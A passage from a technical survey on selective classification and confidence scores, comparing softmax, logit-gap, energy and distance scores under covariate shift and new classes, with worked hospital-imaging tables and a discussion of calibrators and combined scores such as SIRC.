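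The largest logit is 0.7 points better than the largest softmax value at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding errors. Yang and colleagues traced this to ordinary photographs that the networks misclassify. The two scores rank the new-class images almost identically, but the largest logit ranks the ordinary errors higher, which improves its result on a test of OOD detection.

Newer results suggest that detectors are still sensitive to style. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on ImageNet benchmarks at the highest corruption severity. The average AUROC for detecting new classes was 0.634 for the largest softmax value, 0.684 for energy, and 0.716 for SCALE, another existing score. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that detectors built on CLIP performed best when the known classes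 came from ordinary ImageNet photographs and worst when they came from corrupted ones. Adapting CLIP with a few training examples made it depend more on the style of those examples.

Some evaluations still reward a detector for rejecting inputs whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a test that counts sketches and other unusual pictures of known classes as OOD, so a detector succeeds by rejecting them all.

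Training against outliers can add to the problem because it changes the classifier itself. Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on inputs far from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection of most new-class datasets but made a small image network less accurate under covariate shift. On a mixture, the better detection lowers selective risk, but the loss of accuracy raises it.

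### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts scores to match the observed share of correct answers. The usual methods fit one increasing function to all inputs. This cannot fix any of the five causes, because it preserves the order of the scores and so leaves every Fᵢⱼ unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* makes the same argument for a single distribution, where the classifier answers the same inputs at each coverage no matter how much its probabilities improve.

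Two common methods depart slightly from this rule. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which keeps the order of logit gaps but can change the order of the largest softmax values, since these also depend on the smaller logits. The paper finds that the effect on ranking is small. Histogram binning replaces all scores in an interval with one value, which creates ties. Ties can raise an AUROC that is below 0.50. In the two-source example, giving every input the same score would raise the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.50, but only because abstention would then be random.

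Applying a separate function to the scores from each source can change the order between sources while keeping the order within them. In the two-source example, one function could map the scores of right answers on A to 1 and those of wrong answers to 0, and another could do the same for B. Both functions are increasing because each source is already in perfect order, and the failure AUROC on the mixture becomes 1. More generally, if each function turns the score into the probability of being right on that source, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, whatever the source.

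Recalibrating the score for each source corrects shifted scores, differences in scale and differences in error rate, provided that the system knows each input's source at decision time and the hospital has labelled examples from each source. The first condition is realistic for a new scanner, because the scanner's name usually comes with the image, but it fails for new classes. If the hospital knew which images showed an unknown disease, it would refuse them and need no score. Recalibration with an increasing adjustment also keeps the order of inputs within a source, so a strangeness score that is close to chance at finding ordinary errors stays close to chance.

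### A procedure for finding the fault

Three tables are usually enough to locate the problem. They require a test set with source labels, a record of which answers were right, and the scores exactly as the deployed system would compute them. Suppose the disease classifier receives 1,000 images: 500 from its own hospital, 400 from another hospital and 100 of unknown diseases. For simplicity, assume the expected mixture has the same proportions.

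| Score | Own hospital, right | Own hospital, wrong | Other hospital, right | Other hospital, wrong | Unknown diseases, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 330 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 25 | 16 | 150 | 27 | 20 |
| below 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

1. Compute Fᵢⱼ for every pair of sources, together with the share of pairs it covers. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the shares as plain counts of pairs, which is convenient when the test set already has the right proportions. Here, scores in the same band count as ties, and the shares are in brackets.

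| Right answer from | Wrong answer: own hospital | Wrong answer: other hospital | Wrong answer: unknown disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hospital | 0.90 (11%) | 0.98 (27%) | 0.69 (23%) |
| Other hospital | 0.55 (7%) | 0.79 (17%) | 0.24 (14%) |

The mixture has a failure AUROC of 0.74, which is lower than either hospital's own figure. Each cell contributes its share multiplied by 1 − Fᵢⱼ to the loss. Pairs that match a right answer from the other hospital with an unknown disease make up 14% of all pairs but account for 41% of the loss. When there are many sources and the table is large, an evaluator can start with one figure per row, which compares right answers from one source with all wrong answers. Here that figure is 0.86 for the hospital's own images and 0.54 for the other hospital's.

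2. Choose a threshold that the system might use, and compute the share of each source that it answers. At a threshold of 0.7 it answers 87% of its own hospital's images, 18% of the other hospital's and 70% of the unknown diseases. Overall coverage is 58% and selective risk is 15%. The system rejects three quarters of the correct diagnoses at the other hospital, which no overall figure would reveal.

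3. Compute the error rate of each source within bands of the score. If the score means the same thing everywhere, the rates in a row should be about equal.

| Score | Own hospital | Other hospital | Unknown diseases | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 100% | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 39% | 15% | 100% | 26% |
| below 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 65% |

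The third table distinguishes between possible causes of the other hospital's low acceptance rate that look alike in the second. At the same score, the classifier makes fewer errors on images from the other hospital than on images from its own, so the other hospital's scores are too low. Its low acceptance rate would be right only if its images were as unreliable as their scores suggest. If the classifier had made more errors there within each score band, the scores would have been too high, and raising them would have made the problem worse. The evidence comes mainly from the two middle bands, because the top band contains only ten images from the other hospital, too few for a useful comparison.

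To test this diagnosis, we can move the other hospital's images up by one band. The failure AUROC on the mixture then rises from 0.74 to 0.77. At a threshold of 0.7, coverage rises from 58% to 75%, while selective risk stays at 15%. This correction requires knowing only which hospital each image came from. A slightly smaller adjustment would do better, because moving the images up a whole band leaves the other hospital's error rates above the home hospital's.

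The same correction does not help with images of unknown diseases. The classifier still answers 70 of them, which account for most of the 114 remaining errors. The hospital cannot identify these images by scanner or origin, so removing them requires a different or additional score. How urgent this is depends on the mix. With the original scores, the failure AUROC would be 0.85 if unknown diseases made up 1% of the images instead of 10% and the ratio between the two hospitals stayed the same.

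### When the mixture looks better than its parts

Pooling can also make a score look better than it is. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, where a language model answers two questions ten times each. It is right nine times on the first question and once on the second. Answers to the first question all score 1, and answers to the second all score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 for each question, because all answers to the same question have the same score. In their experiments with five models, scores were generally better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For one model, scores were close to chance at the second task.

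This pattern is a form of Simpson's paradox. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a milder case from geology. The distance to the nearest fault predicts where gold deposits lie with an AUROC of 0.89 across a region that extends 129 km from the faults. The AUROC falls to 0.79 within 20 km of a fault and to 0.66 within 5 km. The wider region adds many places that are easy to rule out. An evaluator can inflate a failure AUROC in the same way by adding images that any reasonable score rejects, such as plain textures.

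In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of information by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that person and recomputing the AUROC, which then reflects only differences between people. Doing the same with sources in the two-source example lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.74 when A is ranked above B. When B is ranked above A, the AUROC after the replacement is 0.26, so ranking inputs by their source's average score is worse than ranking them at random.

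Whether the flattering pooled figure is misleading depends on the decision the model is used for. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that comparisons within a medical centre matter most when a model helps decide whom to treat in that centre. Ghinassi and colleagues likewise decline to use results on their pooled benchmark as a summary. But the pooled figure is the relevant one for a selective classifier with one threshold for all images, because users do see fewer errors if the classifier rejects images from a difficult source and answers those from an easy one.

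The benefit depends on the mix of inputs. If the language model in the example stops receiving the easy question, the AUROC falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and abstaining by score becomes no better than abstaining at random. A hospital that plans to use its classifier on images from a single scanner should therefore check the AUROC for that scanner, even if the pooled AUROC is high.

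## Choosing a single confidence score

Recalibrating every score with the same increasing function doesn't change the order of the inputs, so a classifier whose score ranks them badly usually needs a different score. Most candidate scores require almost no extra computation because they use logits the classifier has already computed. Published comparisons differ on which score is best, and the result depends on the classifier, the share of new-class inputs and the coverage at which the system will run.

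### The candidates

Let z₍₁₎ be an input's largest logit and z₍₂₎ the second largest. The table defines five scores and gives their values for three sets of logits, starting with the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the background section.

| Score | Formula | 3, 1, 0 | 13, 11, 10 | 6, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | exp(z₍₁₎) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
| Negative entropy | Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.11 |
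| Largest logit | z₍₁₎ | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Energy | ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 3.17 | 13.17 | 6.02 |
| Logit gap | z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

(Entropy and energy usually have the opposite sign. Here a higher value always means more confidence.)

The second set adds 10 to every logit. This changes neither the softmax values nor the logit gap, but it raises the largest logit and the energy by 10. Researchers who use the largest logit for OOD detection argue that the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, could help to reveal new classes. The drawback for selective prediction is that an input with logits of 13, 12.9 and 10 also gets a high score, although its top two classes are nearly tied.

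Liang and colleagues also test two similar scores. DOCTOR, defined as 1 − 1/Σⱼ pⱼ², orders inputs almost exactly as the largest softmax value does. The geometric gap uses the network's last layer, which computes each logit from the input's features h as zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ. Dividing zⱼ by the length of wⱼ gives the signed distance from h to the plane where that logit is zero, and the score is the difference between the two largest distances. Liang and colleagues propose both the logit gap and the geometric gap, but credit Yann LeCun's group with using the logit gap in 1989 to reject handwritten characters.

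Distance scores compare an input with known examples. A nearest-neighbour score is higher when the input is close to its k nearest training examples. ViM mainly measures how far an input's features lie outside the directions in which the training data vary most. Gogulapati uses a simpler distance, from the input's 512 features to their average over correctly classified images of the predicted class. With u for the features after standardising each one, and c for that average, the score is

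−√( Σᵢ (uᵢ − cᵢ)² / 512 ).

### What happens when the logits are rescaled

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant λ never changes the classifier's answers. It multiplies every logit gap by λ too, so the order of the gaps stays the same. The order of the largest softmax values can change, because each one becomes

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−λgⱼ)),

where gⱼ is the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the logit of class j, and the sum runs over all the other classes. When λ is large, only the runner-up contributes noticeably to the sum, and the order approaches that of the logit gap. Liang and colleagues prove the same limit for entropy and DOCTOR. When λ is small, every class matters, and the order of the largest softmax values approaches that of the largest logit minus the average logit.

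*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example with two inputs and three classes.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | −2, −3, −3 | 0, −0.1, −3 |
| Largest softmax value | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| Largest softmax value, logits divided by 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| Logit gap | 1 | 0.1 |
| Logit gap, logits divided by 3 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Such swaps are rare, according to the paper, because they require finely tuned logits. In its experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling hardly changed how far the scores fell short of the ideal order. Liang and colleagues call the sensitivity to logit scale "disturbing", because anyone can make a softmax score look better or worse by rescaling the logits.

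Larger numbers of classes may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes. For the first of two images, the largest logit is 5 above the runner-up and 6 above each of the other 998. For the second, it is only 1 above the runner-up but 12 above the rest. The largest softmax values are 0.29 and 0.73, so the second image ranks higher. Doubling the logits changes the values to 0.994 and 0.881, and the first image now ranks higher. The order reverses because the 998 unlikely classes together hold most of the first image's probability before the doubling and almost none after it, which leaves the runner-up to determine the ranking. The ranking could therefore be quite sensitive to scale in a network whose unlikely classes have very different logits from one image to the next.

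The logit gap is not always the better score, however. Liang and colleagues simulate four classes of points scattered around the corners of a square, with a linear classifier that makes the best possible decisions. They show that the risk-coverage curves of the softmax scores change when the logits are multiplied by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4. They conclude that there is no natural scale to choose, but this example has one. Each class has a variance of 0.15, so multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax values into the true probabilities. By Chow's rule, no score can then do better. The logit gap is useful because the right scale is normally unknown, and a scale fitted to ordinary inputs may be wrong for shifted ones.

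At 80% coverage in the simulation, the unscaled softmax score rejects points near the centre of the square, where all four classes meet. The geometric gap rejects points along the boundaries between classes, where most errors occur. The geometric gap kept its advantage when Liang and colleagues moved every point by a random amount of up to 0.5 in each direction. Moves of up to 2 thoroughly mixed the classes, and the advantage disappeared at high coverage. Liang and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy a classifier that works so badly.

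### Ten scores on four mixtures

Liang and colleagues compared ten confidence scores on EVA and three other image classifiers, all of which are right on 86% to 89% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of their four tests contains only ordinary photographs, and the other three add corrupted photographs, photographs of new classes, or both, in the shares given earlier. The next table gives EVA's AURC as a percentage for seven of the scores.

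| Score | Ordinary | With corrupted images | With new classes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Largest softmax value | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| Entropy | 4.04 | 7.00 | 13.4 | 7.61 |
| Largest logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| ViM | 8.31 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 |

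The geometric gap is within 0.1 points of the logit gap in every column.

On ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour score has nearly twice the AURC of the logit gap. But it is the better of the two when new classes make up 26% of the inputs, so the better score changes somewhere between 0% and 26%. An evaluator can't find that share from the published AURCs alone, because AURC on a mixture is not an average of the AURCs on its parts, and would have to draw weighted curves for both scores. Xia and Bouganis likewise found that the ranking of methods varies with the share of new-class inputs, the dataset they come from and the relative cost of accepting them.

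The comparison treats the distance scores unevenly. Liang and colleagues set their parameters with about 5,000 ordinary test images instead of the full training set, to imitate a user who has no access to the training data. This may have worsened the results of both ViM and the nearest-neighbour score. But they chose k = 2 for the nearest-neighbour score because it worked best on this same task, and they found its results very sensitive to k. A user without labelled new-class images could not tune k this way.

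### Errors among the most confident answers

The differences are much larger at low coverage. This table gives EVA's average selective risk, again as a percentage, over the first 10% of coverage.

| Score | Ordinary | With corrupted images | With new classes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Largest softmax value | 3.20 | 4.52 | 13.1 | 5.21 |
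| Largest logit | 5.53 | 8.48 | 21.1 | 9.53 |
| Energy | 8.13 | 12.8 | 27.3 | 14.1 |

In the test with new classes, the selective risk for the last three scores rises sharply as coverage approaches zero, almost reaching its full-coverage level of about 34%. A hospital that used one of these scores to have the classifier answer only the most confident cases would get little or no benefit from abstaining on the rest.

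New classes make this spike much worse, but they are not its only cause. Even on ordinary photographs, using the largest softmax value as the confidence score gives an average risk of 3.20% over the first 10% of coverage and 2.36% over the first 50%.

Rounding may contribute. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest softmax value rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17, so all such inputs tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images with a vision transformer. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and cut AURC by nearly three quarters. The difference was tiny for an older kind of network. They recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax.

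EVA is also a vision transformer, but rounding in the softmax cannot explain the whole pattern, because the largest logit and the energy have even worse spikes and neither uses softmax values. The scale of the logits is a more likely cause of the softmax score's spike. In exact arithmetic, multiplying EVA's logits by a large enough constant would make the softmax score rank inputs in the same order as the logit gap, which has no spike. Computing the logit gap directly avoids both problems.

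Other ImageNet classifiers also have poor confidence rankings that a different score can fix. Cattelan and Silva, in *On selective classification under distribution shift*, tested many scores on 84 of them. One simple fix was to divide the logits by their p-norm, (Σⱼ |zⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and use the largest result as the score. With p = 2, the logits 3, 1, 0 and 6, 2, 0 both give 0.949. This score ignores the scale of each input's logits, whereas rescaling some inputs' logits more than others can change their ranking by logit gap. Ignoring scale could help if one source produces larger logits than another, as in the earlier example where the gaps were three times as large.

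In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva found that methods which improved the ranking on ordinary photographs gave similar gains under shift. This helps developers who have only ordinary data for choosing a score, but the finding may not hold for new classes. The shifted data were corrupted photographs and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, so every image still belonged to a known class.

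### Other classifiers and other tasks

The ranking of scores on EVA does not fully hold for the other three ImageNet classifiers that Liang and colleagues tested. The table shows the best score for each classifier on ordinary and new-class photographs. It also compares the logit gap with the largest softmax value over the first 10% of coverage on all three sources. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Best score with new classes | Its AURC | AURC of logit gap | First 10%, logit gap | First 10%, softmax |
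|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | nearest neighbour | 10.8 | 11.7 | 0.34 | 5.21 |
| ConvNext | DOCTOR | 11.3 | 11.8 | 0.34 | 4.04 |
| ResNext | largest logit | 11.9 | 12.8 | 0.38 | 5.36 |
| VOLO | entropy | 12.4 | 13.3 | 0.68 | 1.86 |

When new classes make up a quarter of the inputs, a different confidence score performs best on each classifier. The largest logit is best on ResNext but second worst on EVA. The results are far more consistent at low coverage, where the logit gap clearly outperforms the largest softmax value on all four classifiers.

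Liang and colleagues found no such advantage for the logit gap in two tests with natural covariate shift. On wildlife photographs from familiar and unfamiliar sites, the AURC was 10.0% for the logit gap and 10.1% for the largest softmax value. Over the first 10% of coverage, the softmax score was better, at 1.38% against 1.84%. The largest logit and the energy did much worse on this task, at 27.9% and 34.4% over full coverage. On product reviews by familiar and unfamiliar users, the logit gap had an AURC of 14.2%, slightly worse than the largest softmax value at 14.0% and entropy at 13.8%.

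A near tie is unsurprising for the reviews because they have only five classes, so few unlikely classes can affect the softmax value. But the wildlife task has 178 classes, and the logit gap did not help there either. Any benefit from the logit gap must depend on how a particular network distributes its logits, so developers have to check it on their own classifier. Neither task included new classes.

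Training a network to produce its own confidence score gave no reliable advantage. Liang and colleagues tested SelectiveNet, which learns a second output for deciding when to answer. On CIFAR-10 it matched the logit gap and beat the largest softmax value, but on ImageNet it did worse than both. Jaeger and colleagues tested three other learned scores, and none worked consistently on kinds of data their inventors had not tested.

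### The case for the largest softmax value

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method that they tested beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of shifts. Their comparison adds evidence about the largest logit and Mahalanobis distance, but it did not include the logit gap, so it does not contradict Liang and colleagues' results. The table shows AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with softmax values computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

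| Test | Largest softmax value | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 1.42 | 2.35 | 2.14 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of known classes | 7.00 | 8.61 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted photographs | 6.90 | 7.90 | 8.34 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 25.3 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

As on EVA, the distance score is worse when the classes are known and can be better when they are new. Its gains are modest and unreliable. It improves AURC by 1.9 and 3.3 points on two sets of new classes but is worse on house numbers, which look least like the training data. It does much worse on unfamiliar subtypes, where it more than doubles AURC.

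Jaeger and colleagues tested each shift separately, so these results do not show which score would perform best on a mixture. They also removed the classifier's ordinary errors from the new-class tests, which favours OOD scores. The distance score's advantage in those rows could therefore shrink if the tests included all errors.

Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the score. On ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, the largest softmax value had an AURC of 7.02% with a small convolutional network and 1.42% with the vision transformer. Most of this improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 73% to 92%, while the failure AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. On wildlife photographs from familiar sites, however, the transformer did worse, with an AURC of 8.6% compared with 6.2% for the convolutional network.

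### How far scores fall short as shift grows

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a classifier's selective accuracy falls short of the ideal order at each coverage. It bounds this shortfall by a sum of five terms:

- ambiguity in the true labels
- the limits of the classifier
- errors in ranking
- sampling error
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift

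Only the ranking term depends directly on how the score orders inputs. In the paper's tests, an ensemble of five separately trained networks came closer to the ideal curve than the other methods. Averaging networks can change both the answers and their order, so it can achieve more than a new formula applied to the same logits.

The shortfall grew under shift on the artificial dataset and tissue images mentioned in the background section, and also on CIFAR-10 photographs, where it increased with the severity of the corruption. The paper concludes that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

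This conclusion needs some caution, because the shortfall can grow even if the score ranks errors as well as before. The AUGRC formula makes this easy to see. For a classifier with accuracy a, the excess over the ideal AUGRC is

(1 − failure AUROC) · a(1 − a).

With a failure AUROC of 0.90, the excess is 0.005 for a classifier that is right on 95% of inputs and 0.021 for one that is right on 70%, so this fall in accuracy alone would more than quadruple it. Evaluators who want to know whether a shift has damaged the score should report failure AUROC and accuracy alongside the excess. Users face more errors whether accuracy falls or the ranking gets worse, but a new score can only repair the ranking.

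### When adding a distance does harm

Adding a distance score to a softmax score can make error detection worse on ordinary inputs, though developers may want to add one as a precaution because distance scores sometimes detect new classes better. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 and used logistic regression to predict its errors from the largest softmax value and the entropy. When he added the distance to the centre of the predicted class as a third input, AURC rose from 0.86% to 1.36% and failure AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881.

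The network was wrong on 708 of the 10,000 test images. The next table shows how many of these errors remained among its most confident answers.

| Score | Errors in first 5,000 | Errors in first 7,000 | Errors in first 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 281 |
| Softmax value and entropy | 8 | 43 | 282 |
| Softmax value, entropy and distance | 34 | 111 | 286 |
| Distance | 48 | 157 | 461 |

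Adding the distance to the combined score more than quadrupled the errors among accepted images at 50% coverage but made almost no difference at 90%. Without the distance, the combined score was no better than entropy alone, because entropy and the largest softmax value ranked the images almost identically.

Gogulapati suggests that the softmax values of confident images are so close together that noise in the distance determines their order. For example, 0.9999 and 0.999999 differ by only about 0.0001, but in a two-class problem the corresponding logit gaps are 9.2 and 13.8. Using the logit gap in the regression might therefore reduce the damage to the ranking, but he did not test this. The three-input score nevertheless gave slightly better-calibrated error probabilities, which is another reason not to judge a score's ranking by its calibration.

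The test contained no shifted images, so the experiment shows how much worse this simple distance performs on ordinary inputs, but not whether it performs better on unfamiliar ones.

### Which score to try first

For inputs from known classes, scores based on the differences between logits, including softmax scores, generally worked better in these studies than distances to the training data. There is also good reason to avoid the largest logit and the energy unless a test on the actual classifier supports them, because both can fail badly even without new classes, as they did on the wildlife photographs.

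The evidence is less clear on whether the largest softmax value is good enough. It was a strong baseline for Jaeger and colleagues, who trained their own networks and avoided rounding errors. In Liang and colleagues' tests on ready-made ImageNet classifiers, it left many more errors among the most confident answers than the logit gap did. I would start with the logit gap for a classifier that will run at low coverage, because in these tests it was never much worse than the softmax score and was sometimes far better. At high coverage the two are often close, and either is a reasonable default.

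Whether to use a distance score depends mainly on how many new-class inputs the system will receive. A hospital should therefore compare the distance score with the logit gap at the coverage it plans to use and at the shares of unknown-disease cases it considers plausible. If the distance score helps only with unknown diseases and the logit gap only with ordinary errors, choosing one means losing the benefit of the other. Heng and Soh, among others, have tried to combine the two kinds of information.

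## Combining scores for ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

When inputs come from both known and new classes, the best order in which to accept them depends on the probability that each input belongs to a known class and the probability that the classifier labels it correctly if it does. Distance scores help estimate the first probability, and softmax scores and the logit gap help estimate the second. Researchers have combined the two kinds of score in several ways, which differ mostly in their assumptions about unfamiliar inputs.

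### The best possible order

Let η(x) be the probability, under the mixture, that the classifier's answer to input x is right. Suppose a system answers an input with η = 0.6 and abstains on an equally common one with η = 0.8. Swapping the two decisions leaves coverage unchanged and increases the expected number of right answers. If the system answers inputs with the highest η first, no such swap remains, so this order gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage and therefore the lowest AURC.

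With one in-distribution source and one source of new classes, η has a simple form. Let m(x) be the probability that the answer is right if x is in-distribution. Let L(x) be the density of new-class inputs at x divided by the density of in-distribution inputs, and let ρ be the ratio of their mixture weights. By Bayes' rule, x is in-distribution with probability 1 / (1 + ρL(x)). Every answer to a new-class input is wrong, so

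η(x) = m(x) / (1 + ρL(x)).

A softmax value can at best estimate m. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that even an m close to 1 does not always justify an answer, because images like x may be far more common among the new classes than among the known ones.

The order also depends on the mix of known and unknown diseases. Suppose the disease classifier is right about one kind of image 95% of the time when the disease is known, and such images are equally common among known and unknown diseases. It is right about a second kind only 60% of the time, but unknown diseases never produce such images. The first kind has (m, L) = (0.95, 1) and the second has (0.6, 0).

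| Share of new-class inputs | ρ | η, first kind | η, second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.855 | 0.60 |
| 37% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.475 | 0.60 |

The ranking of the two kinds reverses at ρ = 0.95 / 0.6 − 1 = 0.58, a new-class share of about 37%. Using the wrong weights can raise the error rate substantially. A system that assumes a share of 10% answers the first kind first. If the true share is 50%, it gets 52.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 40% if it had started with the second kind. A system that assumes 50% when the true share is 10% starts with the second kind and gets 40% wrong instead of 14.5%.

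Heng and Soh arrive at the same order through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Among all tests that wrongly reject the first hypothesis equally often, the one that wrongly accepts it least often puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. For selective prediction this ratio is p_c(x) / p_w(x), the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the mixture, then

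η / (1 − η) = (p_c / p_w) · a / (1 − a).

Since a is the same for every input, the likelihood ratio and η rank inputs in the same order. The densities p_c and p_w cover right and wrong answers from any source, so the result holds for any mixture and does not require separate treatment of covariate shift and new classes. However, both densities depend on the mixture weights and change when the mix changes.

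### What in-distribution data cannot reveal

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that the best selector separates inputs with a straight line in two dimensions, one for the classifier's risk on in-distribution inputs and one for the likelihood ratio. This agrees with the formula above, since η(x) ≥ t is the same condition as

m(x) − tρL(x) ≥ t.

The slope of the line depends on the threshold t, so a fixed weighted sum of m and L cannot give the best order at every coverage. L needs more weight as the threshold gets stricter.

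Franc and colleagues also proved that the best selector cannot be learned from in-distribution data alone without assumptions about the distributions. The two kinds of image above show why. Two hospitals could have identical training data and the same share of unknown diseases, but those diseases could look like the first kind of image at one hospital and the second kind at the other. The best order would then differ between the hospitals, so it could not be determined from the training data. Any method that uses only in-distribution data therefore needs an assumption, usually that new-class inputs lie far from the training data.

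### When the weights do not matter

If every source contains only known classes, the formula becomes a weighted average. With source k's weight πₖ, density pₖ and probability of a right answer mₖ,

η(x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x) mₖ(x) / Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x).

Under pure covariate shift, the classifier is equally likely to be right on a given input whichever source it comes from. Every mₖ(x) therefore equals m(x), the weights cancel, and the best order is the same for every mix.

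The cancellation requires a score that uses all the relevant information in the input, which a softmax value does not do. Kamath and colleagues found that when their question-answering model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, the dataset it was trained on, but only about 45% of the time on other datasets. The value 0.6 alone does not distinguish these cases, so information about where a question came from can improve the order in which questions are ranked, even though they all have right answers.

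Adding new classes makes the weights of covariate-shifted sources matter again, because L must then compare new-class inputs with all known-class inputs, including the shifted ones. Suppose a certain kind of blur is ten times as common in images from another hospital, and in images of unknown diseases, as in the home hospital's own images. If 90% of images are the home hospital's own and 10% show unknown diseases, an image with this blur has a 47% chance of showing a known disease. If the home hospital instead supplies 60% and the other hospital 30%, the chance rises to 78%, because the other hospital adds many blurred images of known diseases.

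### Training a second model to predict errors

The most direct approach is to estimate η from examples. Kamath and colleagues did this with a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. They call it a calibrator, but unlike the recalibration methods discussed earlier, it can change the order of the inputs substantially. The procedure is:

1. Train the question-answering model on SQuAD alone.
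2. Run it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that it has not seen and 1,600 questions from another dataset, and record which answers are right.
3. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict this from seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five largest softmax values.
4. Use the forest's estimated probability of a right answer as the confidence score.

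The test used the equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect order | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than two thirds of the improvement at 80% accuracy came from giving the forest several features, which required no unfamiliar data. Passage length was one of the most useful features, and removing it reduced coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more candidate answers, and length also varies between datasets, so it gives some indication of the source.

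The unfamiliar data helped most when they resembled the test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and each helped when the other was the test data. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

A developer could instead add the unfamiliar questions to the main model's training data and keep the largest softmax value as the score. This gave 51.8% coverage at 80% accuracy, less than the calibrator's coverage. But when Kamath and colleagues used examples from the actual test dataset, retraining was better, with an AURC of 0.164 against 0.179 for the calibrator. A calibrator only changes how the answers are ranked, so it cannot correct them as retraining can.

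None of these tests included the equivalent of new classes, but a separate experiment with SQuAD 2.0 comes closer. Some questions in this dataset look much like ordinary ones but have no answer in the passage, so any answer is wrong. Even with the best threshold for this task, the calibrator system scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% from always giving the majority response. A calibrator trained only on answerable questions evidently does not learn to recognise unanswerable ones. Developers could add unanswerable questions to its training data and label every answer to them as wrong, but the result would still depend on how closely those questions resembled the ones users ask.

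A calibrator also reflects the mix of sources in its training data. The mix here was half SQuAD and half another dataset, so a developer who expects a different one should reweight the examples before training.

### SIRC: protecting the softmax score

Xia and Bouganis wanted to detect more new-class inputs without losing the softmax score's ability to find ordinary errors, and without any examples of new classes. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), combines a main score S₁ with a secondary score S₂:

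C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

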